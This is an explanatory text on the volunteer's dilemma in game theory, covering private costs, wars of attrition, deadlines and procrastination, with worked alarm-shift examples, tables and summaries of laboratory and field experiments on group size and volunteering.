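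Diekmann's students had only one try, but Przepiorka and Diekmann's experiment suggests that practice matters. They had 252 students in Zurich play a game in which one player could steal from the others and any single victim could recover everybody's money at a personal cost. When all victims had the same cost, each was less likely to act in a group of five than in a pair. When one victim had a cost of 25 and the rest 35, groups came to rely on the one with the lower cost. In groups of five, that player at first acted less often than in pairs, but caught up over repeated rounds with changing partners.

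Kawagoe and colleagues are more sceptical. In their experiment, the lower-cost member reliably did most of the volunteering only when everybody had the same benefit. In one version of the pair game, one member had a cost of 200 yen and a benefit of 350, while the other had a cost of 400 and a benefit of 600. Risk dominance still favours the outcome in which the lower-cost member volunteers, but 33 per cent of them did, against 47 per cent of their partners, and in six of the fifteen pairs nobody did. This is probably because one player had the lower cost while the other had more to gain, so the players had two plausible rules for deciding whose job it was.

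Quantal response equilibrium was the model that best fitted both their data and Diekmann's. It assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always, and expect the same of others. Ann then can't count on Ben to answer nine times in ten, so she has more reason to answer herself, and Ben has less reason to answer as she becomes more likely to. The model fitted only slightly better than one in which people dislike unequal payoffs, and with ten to fifteen groups in each version of the game, the experiment could not clearly distinguish the two.

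### When people know only their own cost

Ann's low cost helps the pair coordinate only if Ben knows about it, and often he doesn't. Small private differences in cost leave the results of the mixed equilibrium almost unchanged, as in the purification argument, but large ones change how group size affects failure.

Let everyone have the same benefit *b* and draw a cost from the same distribution, and let F(x) be the chance that a person's cost is at most *x*. Each person knows only their own cost and, like Ann and Ben in the purification example, answers if it is below some cutoff c\*. A person whose cost is exactly c\* must be indifferent:

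b − c\* = b × [1 − (1 − F(c\*))^(n − 1)], and therefore c\* = b(1 − F(c\*))^(n − 1).

The right-hand side is the benefit multiplied by the chance that nobody else answers. It falls as c\* rises, so only one cutoff satisfies the equation. The job goes undone with probability (1 − F(c\*))^n, the chance that all *n* costs are above the cutoff.

If the benefit is 1 and costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then F(c\*) = c\* and the equation becomes c\* = (1 − c\*)^(n − 1). For two people, c\* = 1 − c\*, so the cutoff is 0.5.

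| People | Cutoff | Chance that nobody acts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

When some people mind the job less than others, larger groups fail less often than smaller ones. Each person still becomes less willing to act as the group grows, as happens when everyone minds the job equally, but a larger group is also more likely to include someone who barely minds doing it. That person acts even when others probably will.

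As the group grows, the failure rate approaches the lowest possible cost divided by *b*. The cutoff falls towards the lowest possible cost because, if it settled any higher, a fixed share of an ever larger group would act, somebody else would almost certainly do the job, and a person at the cutoff would do better to hold back. At the cutoff, the chance that nobody else acts is always c\*/b, and in a large group one more person hardly changes the chance of failure, so the failure rate is close to c\*/b. In the table the lowest cost is zero, so the failure rate falls towards zero. When everyone has the same cost *c*, the limit is *c*/*b*, as in the ordinary alarm game.

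### How every member can gain while the job is done less often

The failure rate can fall to zero only if the range of possible costs starts at zero. On the alarm shift, suppose that the benefit is 10 and costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3. A member with cost *c* then expects a payoff of 10 minus the smaller of *c* and the cutoff.

| People | Cutoff | Chance that nobody answers | Payoff if own cost is 1 | Payoff if own cost is 2 | Payoff if own cost is 3 |
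|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.06 | 9 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 9 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 9 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

A shift of five misses nearly twice as many alarms as a shift of two, yet no member is worse off and most are better off. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2025) prove the general result that, when costs are private, the probability of success can fall as the group grows, but no member's expected payoff falls, and it rises for those whose costs are high enough.

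Both can happen because members' payoffs depend on effort as well as missed alarms. When the group grows from two people to five, the average member loses about 0.48 through extra missed alarms but saves about 0.83 in effort. Each person gets up less often, and those who still get up are the ones who mind it least. When everyone minded getting up equally, the loss and the saving cancelled exactly.

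The staff therefore have reason to welcome the larger shift, but it is worse for patients, who gain nothing from the saved effort. If a hospital asked its staff whether the larger shift worked better, they could all honestly say yes.

Battaglini and Palfrey show that as the group grows without limit, every member's expected payoff approaches that of a single person who has the lowest possible cost and does the job alone, which is what members would get if there were no free-rider problem. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) contains a similar limit for a game in which members can wait for one another. The group's total loss compared with the best arrangement still grows, and Battaglini and Palfrey prove that it grows without bound even if the lowest possible cost is zero. When costs are between 0 and 1 and the benefit is 1, the best arrangement is for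 the member with the lowest cost to act every time. Compared with that, the average member loses 0.21 in a pair, 0.15 in a group of ten and 0.03 in a group of a hundred, but the total loss rises from 0.4 to 1.5 to 3.3.

### What people did when costs were private

Healy and Pate also ran sessions in which students knew their own cost but not exactly what the others' costs were. Average volunteering rose from 37.5 to 46.5 per cent. In pairs, 78 per cent of low-cost players and 36 per cent of high-cost players volunteered, whereas in equilibrium all the low-cost players and none of the high-cost players would have. Groups of six failed 18 per cent of the time and pairs 21 per cent, although Healy and Pate had predicted that pairs would fail less often. The extra volunteers didn't make the groups better off, because many of them duplicated each other's work.

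A field experiment found much less sign of a cutoff. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate forum comments for hate speech. They then asked for one volunteer per team to rate 30 more, and promised every member a bonus of 0.90 euros if at least one did. Workers learned how long the first batch had taken them and how long it had taken others, which gave them a rough idea of how burdensome the job was for everyone. If that burden is spread evenly across workers, from nothing to the full value of the bonus, the share who volunteer should drop from 38 per cent in a team of three to 8 per cent in a team of 30 and 1 per cent in a team of 300. The actual share stayed between 51 and 55 per cent at all three sizes, and a worker's own burden made little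 difference.

Workers who thought that a teammate would volunteer were more likely to do so themselves, the reverse of free-riding. The purpose of the work also seems to have mattered, since team size did affect volunteering in a further experiment where Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that their decision had no importance beyond the money. In the original teams of 300, roughly 150 people offered to do a job that needed one. None of them could see whether anyone else had already come forward, so those with the lowest costs could not go first and spare the rest.

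## What changes when agents can wait for someone else to act?

A real alarm usually keeps ringing until somebody comes. A nurse who stays seated can hear that no colleague has gone yet and can still get up later, so each person decides how long to wait. Every minute of ringing hurts everyone, but only the first person to get up makes the effort that ends it. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) give the examples of a baby crying at night, a shared toilet that needs cleaning and a university department without a head.

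Suppose that an immediate answer is worth 10 to each person on the shift, that the effort of answering takes 2 off the answerer's payoff, and that each minute of ringing reduces both amounts by about a tenth. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg note in *Preemption Contests Between Groups* (2019) that discounting the effort along with the benefit is a common assumption in this literature. Under this assumption, delay shrinks whatever payoff a person ends up with.

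### How long identical colleagues hold out

If Ann goes now she gets 8, and if she goes a minute later she gets about 0.8 less. By holding out she may save the effort of 2, if a colleague gives in first. She is indifferent when the loss from another moment's ringing equals the chance that somebody else goes in that moment, multiplied by what she would save. Bulow (2004) derives this condition for two players in lecture notes on wars of attrition. Writing ρ for the rate at which delay eats into payoffs, here 0.1 a minute, it becomes

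chance per minute that one of the others goes = ρ(b − c)/c.

In the alarm example, Ann's colleagues must go at a combined rate of 0.4 a minute. On a shift of five, that is 0.1 a minute for each of her four colleagues, and Ann must go at the same rate. All five together go at a rate of 0.5 a minute, so the alarm rings for two minutes on average. The average is 75 seconds on a shift of two and nearly two and a half minutes on a shift of a hundred.

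Each person still expects a payoff of 8, and the five together still lose 8 compared with a rota. But when people can wait, somebody always comes and two people almost never come together, so the whole loss comes from delay rather than from unanswered alarms and needless trips. Patients may well be worse off. If the harm to them grows at the same pace, an answer from a shift of five loses an average of 17 per cent of its value before it comes, whereas the same five people with a single chance to act would leave 13 per cent of alarms unanswered.

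Now suppose the ward turns the volume down, so a minute of ringing bothers the staff half as much. They hold out twice as long, so each still expects a loss of 8, but the patient waits twice as long. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, prove a similar result for groups whose members have different, private costs. When delay bothers the members less, the job takes longer, and their loss does not vanish even as the bother approaches zero.

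### The cheapest person gives in first

How long people wait for someone else to do a job depends on how much they mind doing it. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied a group in which everyone values the job equally but knows only how much they themselves mind doing it. Someone who minds it less saves less by leaving it to another person, and loses more from each minute of delay because their payoff from acting is larger. They therefore give in sooner, and the person who minds the job least ends up doing it.

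Silence therefore carries information. If costs on the shift are equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, and nobody has moved for a while, everybody can infer that no colleague has a cost of, say, 1.4 or less. This cutoff climbs as the ringing goes on. A person whose cost equals the cutoff must be just indifferent between going now and holding out for another moment, so the condition above must hold for them. The chance that one of the others goes depends on how many others there are, how closely their costs cluster just above the cutoff, and how fast the cutoff is climbing. Only one speed satisfies the condition at each point. Adding up the time the cutoff takes to reach *c* gives the waiting time of a person with that cost:

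T(c) = ((n − 1)/ρ) × ∫ x f(x) / [(b − x)(1 − F(x))] dx,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible cost up to *c*, F(x) is the chance that a person's cost is at most *x*, and f(x) is its density. A person with the lowest possible cost goes at once. For the alarm the formula gives these times:

| People on the shift | Someone with cost 1.5 goes after | Someone with cost 2 goes after | Average time until anybody goes |
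|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 seconds | 1 min 17 s | 1 min 1 s |
| 5 | 1 min 40 s | 5 min 9 s | 1 min 14 s |
| 10 | 3 min 45 s | 11 min 36 s | 1 min 13 s |
| 100 | 41 minutes | 2 h 8 min | 1 min 7 s |

The right person does the job, nobody duplicates it, and the price of free-riding is lost time.

### Larger groups and longer waits

Each member holds out far longer on a larger shift, but a larger shift is more likely to include someone who hardly minds going. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that adding members leaves no one worse off. For any one member, the chance that somebody else will have acted by a given time rises with the size of the group. A member with a cost of 3, who never goes, expects a payoff of 8.1 on a shift of two and 8.6 on a shift of five. When everyone had to decide at once, the same person expected only 7.5 and 8.3.

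The patient's wait depends on every member of the shift, including the one whose point of view Battaglini and Palfrey take. The wait can get longer even as every member becomes better off, as happens here when the shift grows from two people to five. Beyond five, it shortens slightly but never falls below about 67 seconds, because even the most willing person on a very large shift has a cost of 1 and some reason to wait for another like them. If some people did not mind the job at all, the wait would approach zero as the group grew.

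The answer changes again if people differ in how much they want the job done. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* covers a case in which everyone has the same known cost, but the value each person places on the job is private and may be as low as zero. The share of the job's value lost to delay then equals the cost divided by the highest possible value anyone could place on the job. If the cost is 2 and the highest possible value is 10, a fifth of the job's value is lost, regardless of group size.

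### What a deadline does

Bilodeau and Slivinski asked who volunteers when everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits. If members can wait indefinitely, any of them may turn out to be the volunteer, just as when everyone has a single chance to volunteer. That is no longer true of every member when the waiting has an end date.

Suppose that Ann and Ben share an office with a rattling fan, and both go home in an hour. For each of them, a minute of the noise is as bad as one unit of effort. Stopping the rattle would take Ann 10 units of effort and Ben 20. After minute 40, Ben will never do it because less than 20 minutes of noise remain. Ann knows this, so if the fan is still rattling at minute 40, she will stop it herself. Between minutes 20 and 40, Ben would therefore rather put up with the noise until Ann acts. Ann can work this out too, so she gains nothing by waiting beyond minute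 20. The same reasoning applies to the first 20 minutes, so she stops the rattle straight away.

With everything else equal, the volunteer is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the one most impatient for the result, or the one who will enjoy it longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski conclude that professors close to retirement are less likely to take on running a department. In their model nobody delays, but this depends on Ann and Ben knowing each other's costs exactly and trusting each other to reason through every step.

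When nobody's cost stands out, a deadline works less neatly. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, solved a version with identical players who choose in each of a fixed number of periods whether to act. The reasoning starts from the last period and works backwards. In each period, players who have not yet acted must be indifferent between acting now and letting the period pass. If nobody acts, they will be equally indifferent in the next period, so reaching that period is worth exactly what they would get by acting in it. The chance that a given player acts is then

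p = 1 − [(cost of acting now) / (cost of letting the period pass)]^(1/(n − 1)).

When a period passes without anyone acting, an agent loses the difference between its payoff if someone else acts now and its payoff if it has to act itself one period later. The formula is the same as in the ordinary alarm game, which is played again each period with a different stake.

Suppose the shift has four chances to answer, a minute apart. An answer is worth 10 to each person at the first chance, then 9, 8 and 7, and whoever answers spends effort worth 2. If nobody answers by the fourth chance, everyone gets nothing. If Ann waits at the first chance, she gets 10 if a colleague answers, or 7 if nobody does and she answers a minute later. The difference is 3, and it is also 3 at the second and third chances. At the last chance it is 7, because she gets nothing if nobody answers.

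| People on the shift | Each goes, at each of the first three chances | Each goes, at the last chance | Somebody goes at the first chance | Nobody ever goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 71% | 56% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 10% | 27% | 40% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 4% | 13% | 36% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 34% | 8.3% |

When workers can wait for someone else to act, fewer alarms go unanswered than when they had only one chance to respond, but many answers come late. Larger shifts respond more slowly and less reliably. In this version everyone dislikes the job equally, so a larger shift has no unusually willing member to make up for the longer waits.

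Without the deadline, the value of an answer would keep falling by 1 a minute, and five people would keep answering at the low rate until an answer was worth no more than the effort. After the first four chances, 13 per cent of alarms would still be ringing, against 4.6 per cent with the deadline, but only 1.7 per cent would never be answered. The staff's expected payoff is 8 either way. The deadline therefore helps a patient for whom an answer after four minutes is useless, and harms one for whom late help is still much better than none.

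Competition between groups can also reduce waiting. Barbieri and colleagues analyze a contest in which the first person to act wins a prize for their whole group, as when company heads lobby on behalf of rival industries. Each person still hopes a colleague will take on the burden, but a long wait risks losing the prize to another group, and people delay less when more groups compete.

### Volunteers against the clock

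In Campos-Mercade's formula, if waiting carries no penalty before the deadline, the chance of acting is zero until the last period. A 2017 experiment by Babcock, Recalde and colleagues, reported in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, had this structure. They put 150 University of Pittsburgh students into anonymous groups of three for ten rounds, with new groups each round. Each group had two minutes in which any member could click a button. The one who clicked received $1.25 and the other two $2 each, while everyone got $1 if nobody clicked. If several people clicked simultaneously, the computer randomly picked one as the volunteer.

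Somebody clicked in 84.2 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Two-thirds of the clicks came in the last two seconds. Groups did somewhat worse with practice, as the success rate fell from 88.4 per cent in the first five rounds to 80 per cent in the last five.

Women volunteered 48 per cent more often than men, an average of 3.4 times in ten rounds compared with 2.3, although everyone had the same payoffs. Measures of risk-taking, altruism, agreeableness and conformity did not explain the gap. Babcock and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 117 students in all-female or all-male sessions, where participants could see that everyone in the room was the same sex. Women now volunteered 2.71 times on average and men 2.67, and the groups succeeded about as often as before.

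Babcock and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive the gap. If everybody expects women to step forward, a man in a mixed room has less reason to think that his own click will be needed, and a woman has more. Sex then works like a visible difference in cost, because it helps people guess who will go first, but the women it singles out find the job no easier than the men do. The evidence fits this explanation better than one based on fixed differences in character, which should have produced a gap in the single-sex sessions too. The free-riding affected who lost money far more than it affected whether the group succeeded.

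In a further experiment, a fourth participant looked at photographs of the three group members and asked one to volunteer. In mixed-sex groups, each woman had a 39 per cent chance of being asked and each man 27 per cent. Both male and female requesters asked women disproportionately often. People who were asked volunteered 65.5 per cent of the time and the others 14 per cent. Groups found a volunteer 93.5 per cent of the time, and a third of the volunteers acted within ten seconds. Requests made groups more likely to find a volunteer and to find one sooner, but they directed more of the work to women. Outside the laboratory, when a large public university emailed 3,271 academics to ask for volunteers for faculty senate committees, 7 per cent of the women and 2.6 per cent of the men agreed.

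In *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) had paid participants play a game in which everybody's payoff fell as time passed, though the volunteer always got less than the rest. On average, participants volunteered earlier than in equilibrium, and more readily when the cost was low. Their willingness to free-ride varied widely, and groups largely failed to settle on a single person who would act at once. This failure does little to test Bilodeau and Slivinski's prediction, because all the players had the same payoffs and no one was the natural choice. In Campos-Mercade's experiment, where delay cost somebody else money, students waited longer to act in larger groups.

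### Procrastinators

People may also put off a job because effort today matters more to them than a benefit next week, even if they would happily promise to do it tomorrow. *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemma With Procrastinators* (Shi, 2025) models two players with this bias, such as two friends who both want a trip that one of them has to plan. When their biases are similar, there is an equilibrium in which both act at random times, and the delay grows if either becomes more prone to procrastinate.

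If one of two people who could plan a trip is a much worse procrastinator than the other, then in the only stationary equilibrium (one in which their behaviour does not depend on how much time has passed), the milder procrastinator plans the trip and the other does not. Even if both procrastinate, the trip may get planned sooner than it would by two people who never do, because the difference in how much they procrastinate settles whose job it is.

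### Joint projects that dwindle or stall

Unlike someone answering an alarm, colleagues developing a new drug together cannot be sure that any amount of work will succeed, and they may not see how hard the others are trying. In Bonatti and Hörner's *Collaborating* (2011), members of such a team work less and put work off. Their effort declines over time but doesn't stop, and larger teams take longer to succeed, if they succeed at all.

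Deadlines reduce the problem, but Bonatti and Hörner find that better monitoring may not. This may be because each member judges the project partly by its lack of results so far. If Ben can see that Ann did little last month, he can blame the lack of results on her rather than on the project. He then stays hopeful and keeps working, so Ann has less to lose by slacking.

A group member who delays work may still do it rather than leave it to others. In *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, Külpmann (2025) distinguishes free-riding (working less) from a last-minute rush (working later). A manager who sees a burst of activity just before the due date may be looking at either.

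Some shared jobs need several people to commit publicly, one after another. Battaglini and Palfrey analyse such efforts, including protests, picket lines and international agreements. Each person who joins pays a private cost and cannot withdraw, and everyone benefits once enough people have joined. Early volunteers encourage others because the group then needs fewer people. But everyone also knows that those who have not yet joined have higher costs. When the group needs only one more person, the job always gets done eventually, provided that someone left has a cost below the benefit. When it needs two or more, the effort can stop for good.

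Suppose the benefit is 10, three colleagues have not joined, and the job needs two of them. Because they have not joined so far, each one's cost must be at least 8, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 12. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that another will join too. A colleague whose cost is above 10 never will. The chance that at least one of the other two has a cost below 10 is only 75 per cent, so nobody joins. Yet half the time, at least two of the three have costs below 10 and would have gained by doing the job together. Battaglini and Palfrey call this stopping "cold turkey", and show that in their model it happens with some probability in every equilibrium of a finite group.

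A very large group succeeds almost at once or not at all, depending on how the number of people needed grows with the group's size. It can succeed if that number grows more slowly than the two-thirds power of the group's size, so if the group becomes a thousand times larger, the number needed must grow less than a hundredfold. A campaign that always needs one per cent of its members to join will therefore fail once it is large enough. A job that needs a fixed number of people, such as two for a lift, meets the condition. Larger groups failed at such jobs more often when identical people had one chance to act, but when people can wait and some of them hardly mind the work, a very large group can do the lift almost immediately.

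## Do people volunteer as often as the equilibrium predicts?

When identical people have one chance to answer an alarm, the mixed equilibrium predicts that on a larger shift each person answers less often and the alarm goes unanswered more often. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper that borrows the game, reports that experimenters have found evidence that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but typically no evidence that larger groups fail more often.

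### Does each person volunteer less in a larger group?

*Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (Franzen, 1995) was an early test of very large groups. In a questionnaire, each of 203 participants faced a single volunteer's dilemma with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 20, 50 or 100 co-players. Franzen formed the groups and paid people only afterwards. Participants volunteered more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. They volunteered less in larger groups, though the rate did not fall with every increase in size. With only about 25 people at each size, chance alone can easily move a rate by ten percentage points, so these irregularities probably mean little.

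Franzen also ran three other one-shot games. Group size made no difference to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or in chicken, where everyone wants somebody else to give way. Larger groups did cooperate less in the assurance game, where players benefit from cooperating only if others cooperate too. So being told that the group was large did not by itself make people less helpful.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 play 20 rounds, which gave them time to learn. Each player received 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if no one did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The benefit of having a volunteer was therefore 0.8 per player, and the ratio of cost to benefit was 0.25. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts.

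The results of the largest laboratory test are less clear. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia over the internet and had 648 participants each decide once whether to volunteer. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros. Groups had 3, 15, 39 or about 100 members (103 at the lower cost and 92 at the higher), and participants knew the exact size of their group.

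| People in the group | Cost 5: equilibrium | Cost 5: observed | Cost 8: equilibrium | Cost 8: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 39 | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

Volunteering fell between groups of 3 and groups of 15, then stopped falling. At the lower cost, the equilibrium rate drops by a factor of more than 40 from the smallest group to the largest, while the observed rate dropped by about a third. A higher cost clearly discouraged volunteers only in groups of 3. In groups of 39, the same share volunteered at either cost.

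Kopányi-Peuker also asked people why they had made their choices. Those who held back mostly said that they had expected somebody else to volunteer, which is the reasoning the model assumes. Volunteers agreed more strongly that they wanted to be sure of earning something than that they wanted to make everybody better off. In the group of 103, volunteering guaranteed 5 euros, but 22 people volunteered, so any one of them would have earned 10 by holding back. Harsanyi's theory, under which players take what they can guarantee themselves, describes these volunteers better than the mixed equilibrium does, although it predicts that the other 81 would have volunteered too.

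Women volunteered more than men, and economics students volunteered less than others. Participants in Valencia volunteered more than those in Amsterdam, but the difference seems to reflect what they studied, since 67 per cent of the Amsterdam group had a background in economics, compared with 18 per cent of the Valencia group.

### Does a larger group fail more often?

In laboratory experiments, Goeree and colleagues found that rounds without a volunteer became rarer as groups grew, the opposite of what the equilibrium predicts. In an earlier experiment by Healy and Pate, groups of six also ended up without a volunteer slightly less often than pairs did.

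Kopányi-Peuker's groups also found a volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 67 per cent of the groups of three found one, close to the equilibrium figure of 65. When it cost 8 euros, 41 per cent did, against 28 in equilibrium. All 16 groups of 15 found a volunteer. In equilibrium, a group of that size would fail 48 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 79 per cent at the higher one, and the chance of all 16 succeeding would be less than one in a million.

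There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so a single success is weak evidence of how often such groups fail. The number of volunteers is better evidence, because if each of 103 people volunteers with a probability of about 0.2, the chance that none of them does is negligible.

Large groups had too many volunteers. In the group of 103, 22 people volunteered and together spent 110 euros on a job that needed only 5. Even so, members of that group earned 8.93 euros on average, compared with 5 in the mixed equilibrium. At the higher cost, members of the group of 92 earned 8.52 euros instead of 2. Groups of three were less reliable at getting the job done, and they earned only 61 per cent of the maximum possible at the lower cost and 34 per cent at the higher one.

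### How noise reverses the prediction

Goeree and colleagues explain the success of larger groups with quantal response equilibrium, the model of imperfect choice that also fitted Kawagoe and colleagues' unequal-cost games best. In its usual version, the logit model, the probability that each player volunteers is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [b(1 − p)^(n − 1) − c])).

The expression in square brackets is the average advantage of volunteering over holding back, which is zero in the mixed equilibrium. The precision λ measures how strongly this advantage affects people's choices. When λ is zero, people ignore the advantage and volunteer with probability one half. As λ grows without limit, the model approaches the ordinary mixed equilibrium.

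Goeree and colleagues estimated a precision of 11.0 from all the groups together. In *Application*, Bland re-estimated the model from the same data with a different statistical method and got 11.1. At that precision, people choose an action that is better by 0.1 about three times as often as the other. The table compares Bland's fitted rates with the Nash rates from the mixed equilibrium and gives the chance of failure that each implies.

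| People in the group | Nash: each volunteers | Nash: nobody does | Fitted: each volunteers | Fitted: nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Noise in players' choices pulls every volunteering rate towards one half. In a group of 12, volunteering and holding back are equally good at the Nash rate of 0.12. Perfectly precise players can keep volunteering at that rate, but noisy players who see no difference between two actions choose each of them half the time. Volunteering becomes less worthwhile as more people do it, and the rate settles at about 0.20, where the disadvantage is large enough to deter most people. The chance that nobody else volunteers is then only 9 per cent, so a volunteer does 0.13 worse on average than someone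 who holds back, but people still volunteer one time in five.

In pairs, the Nash rate of 0.75 is above one half, so noise lowers the volunteering rate to 0.67 and pairs fail more often. In groups of three, the Nash rate is exactly one half, so noise has no effect.

The effect on group success is much larger than the effect on any one person, because it multiplies across members. Raising each person's rate of volunteering from 0.12 to 0.20 in a group of 12 cuts the failure rate from 22 per cent to 7 per cent. The reversal is incomplete in the smallest groups, where the fitted failure rate rises slightly between two people and three before it starts to fall. Kopányi-Peuker notes that the reversal also requires enough noise in people's choices. Players who made almost no errors would reproduce the Nash pattern over any ordinary range of group sizes.

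In a very large group, somebody else will almost certainly act, so a volunteer only loses *c*. The logit formula then gives a volunteering rate of 1/(1 + exp(λc)), which is about 10 per cent with Bland's estimate. The rate cannot fall below that however many people join. If a hundred people each volunteered 10 per cent of the time, the job would be left undone about once in 30,000 tries, compared with one in four in the mixed equilibrium.

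Goeree and colleagues attribute the noise to unobserved random effects, which makes their model a close relative of the one with private costs. It is as if each person's cost shifted by a random amount in every round, for reasons nobody else can see. The logit model sets no lower limit on these shifts, so in a large enough group someone's cost will almost certainly fall low enough for them to volunteer, and the failure rate approaches zero as the group grows. The noise may come from carelessness, kindness or boredom, and a good fit does not show which.

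The reversal also depends on how much is at stake. If the benefit and the cost were ten times as large and the precision stayed at 11, the floor would drop from 10 per cent to less than one in a billion, and all but enormous groups would follow the Nash pattern again.

### Tastes for helping, and a dislike of wasted effort

In the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, some people volunteered much more often than others who faced the same payoffs. These differences were larger than shared noise allows, so Goeree and colleagues tried two versions of the model in which each person has their own fixed taste.

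One version adds a "warm glow", δ, to the payoff from volunteering, so that the advantage becomes

b(1 − p)^(n − 1) − c + δ,

where *p* is now the average rate in the population. A person with a high δ enjoys volunteering for its own sake. The other version gives each person a dislike, γ, of volunteering when somebody else has done so too. The advantage then becomes

b(1 − p)^(n − 1) − c − γ × [1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)],

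where the last bracket is the chance that at least one other person volunteers. This dislike matters more in larger groups, where duplication is more likely.

Surprisingly, Bland estimates a negative average taste for volunteering, or warm glow, of −0.36, so the typical participant behaved as if volunteering cost 0.56 instead of 0.2. Individual values range from about −0.9 to 0.2, and only a minority are positive. In the other version, the average dislike of duplication is 0.47, more than twice the cost of volunteering.

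Larger groups still fail less often in both versions. The fitted rates imply that pairs fail 23 per cent of the time and groups of 12 fail 6 per cent with a warm glow, compared with 19 and 11 per cent with a dislike of duplication. Differences between people come from quite different motives in the two models, and those motives are harder to pin down. Bland's estimates of the tastes differ noticeably from the original ones, even though the two sets of predicted volunteer rates agree to within a couple of percentage points. Several combinations of taste and noise evidently produce much the same behaviour.

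Noise alone also fits Kopányi-Peuker's data poorly. The logit formula gives the observed 21 per cent in the group of 103 if the precision is about 0.26 per euro. With that precision, 41 per cent should have volunteered in groups of three, but only 31 per cent did. At the higher cost, the precision that fits the group of 92 implies 34 per cent in groups of three, but only 20 per cent volunteered. A simpler description is that between a tenth and a quarter of people volunteer in any group of 15 or more, and the exact group size makes little difference.

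### Volunteering at work

In laboratory games, volunteering costs players money and affects nothing beyond the payoffs. Hillenbrand and colleagues instead hired online workers, for whom volunteering meant spending time rating forum comments, and the researchers wanted the ratings. Just over half of the workers volunteered, whatever the size of their team. At that rate, a team of three would have no volunteer about 12 per cent of the time, and a team of 30 would practically always have at least one.

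One explanation might be that the workers didn't mind the extra task or hadn't understood the incentives. Hillenbrand and colleagues checked this with two further sets of workers, whose choice affected only their own pay. Of these workers, 68.4 per cent did the second round when that was the only way to earn the 0.90 euros, and 27.1 per cent did it when it earned them nothing. The task was therefore a burden to many people. The team rate of 53.1 per cent lies between these two figures, as expected if some workers hoped to collect the bonus without working. So there was free-riding, but it was no more common in a team of 300 than in a team of three.

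Most of the workers had noticed the size of their team, since 93 per cent recalled it correctly afterwards. The result held up in a replication with 2,733 participants on the same platform, which found rates between 52.2 and 54.5 per cent.

Workers who said the work was more burdensome were less likely to volunteer, but how long they had taken on the first round did not predict whether they volunteered. Hillenbrand and colleagues measured burden with an index that combined four answers, covering how tiring, dull and upsetting the work was and how little the worker cared about data quality. A worker one standard deviation above the average on this index had roughly a 44 per cent chance of volunteering, compared with 53 per cent for an average worker. The index is an imperfect measure of the burden of volunteering. Workers answered after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice,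 and caring about data quality is more a reason to help than a sign that the work was less burdensome.

### Expecting others to volunteer

Hillenbrand and colleagues asked each worker how likely it was that at least one teammate would volunteer, and paid for accurate answers. The average answer was 61 per cent in teams of three and about 70 per cent in teams of 30 and 300. The true figures were 76 per cent in teams of three and practically 100 per cent in the larger ones. So workers overestimated the chance that the bonus depended on them, which might explain some of the volunteering in large teams.

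Taken literally, the answer that 29 teammates have only a 70 per cent chance of producing a volunteer implies that each is about 4 per cent likely to volunteer. The answers from teams of three imply 37 per cent. Most workers surely did not calculate these rates, but on average their guesses about one another were nearer to the equilibrium rates than their own behaviour was.

These workers volunteered more when they expected a teammate to do it, whereas free-riders would volunteer less. A straight line fitted to the data puts the share who volunteered at about 20 per cent among those certain that nobody else would, and about 70 per cent among those certain that somebody would. Hillenbrand and colleagues call this conditional volunteering. It resembles a common finding in experiments where everyone can contribute a part, but in those experiments an extra contribution adds to the total, while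 a second volunteer here added nothing to the bonus.

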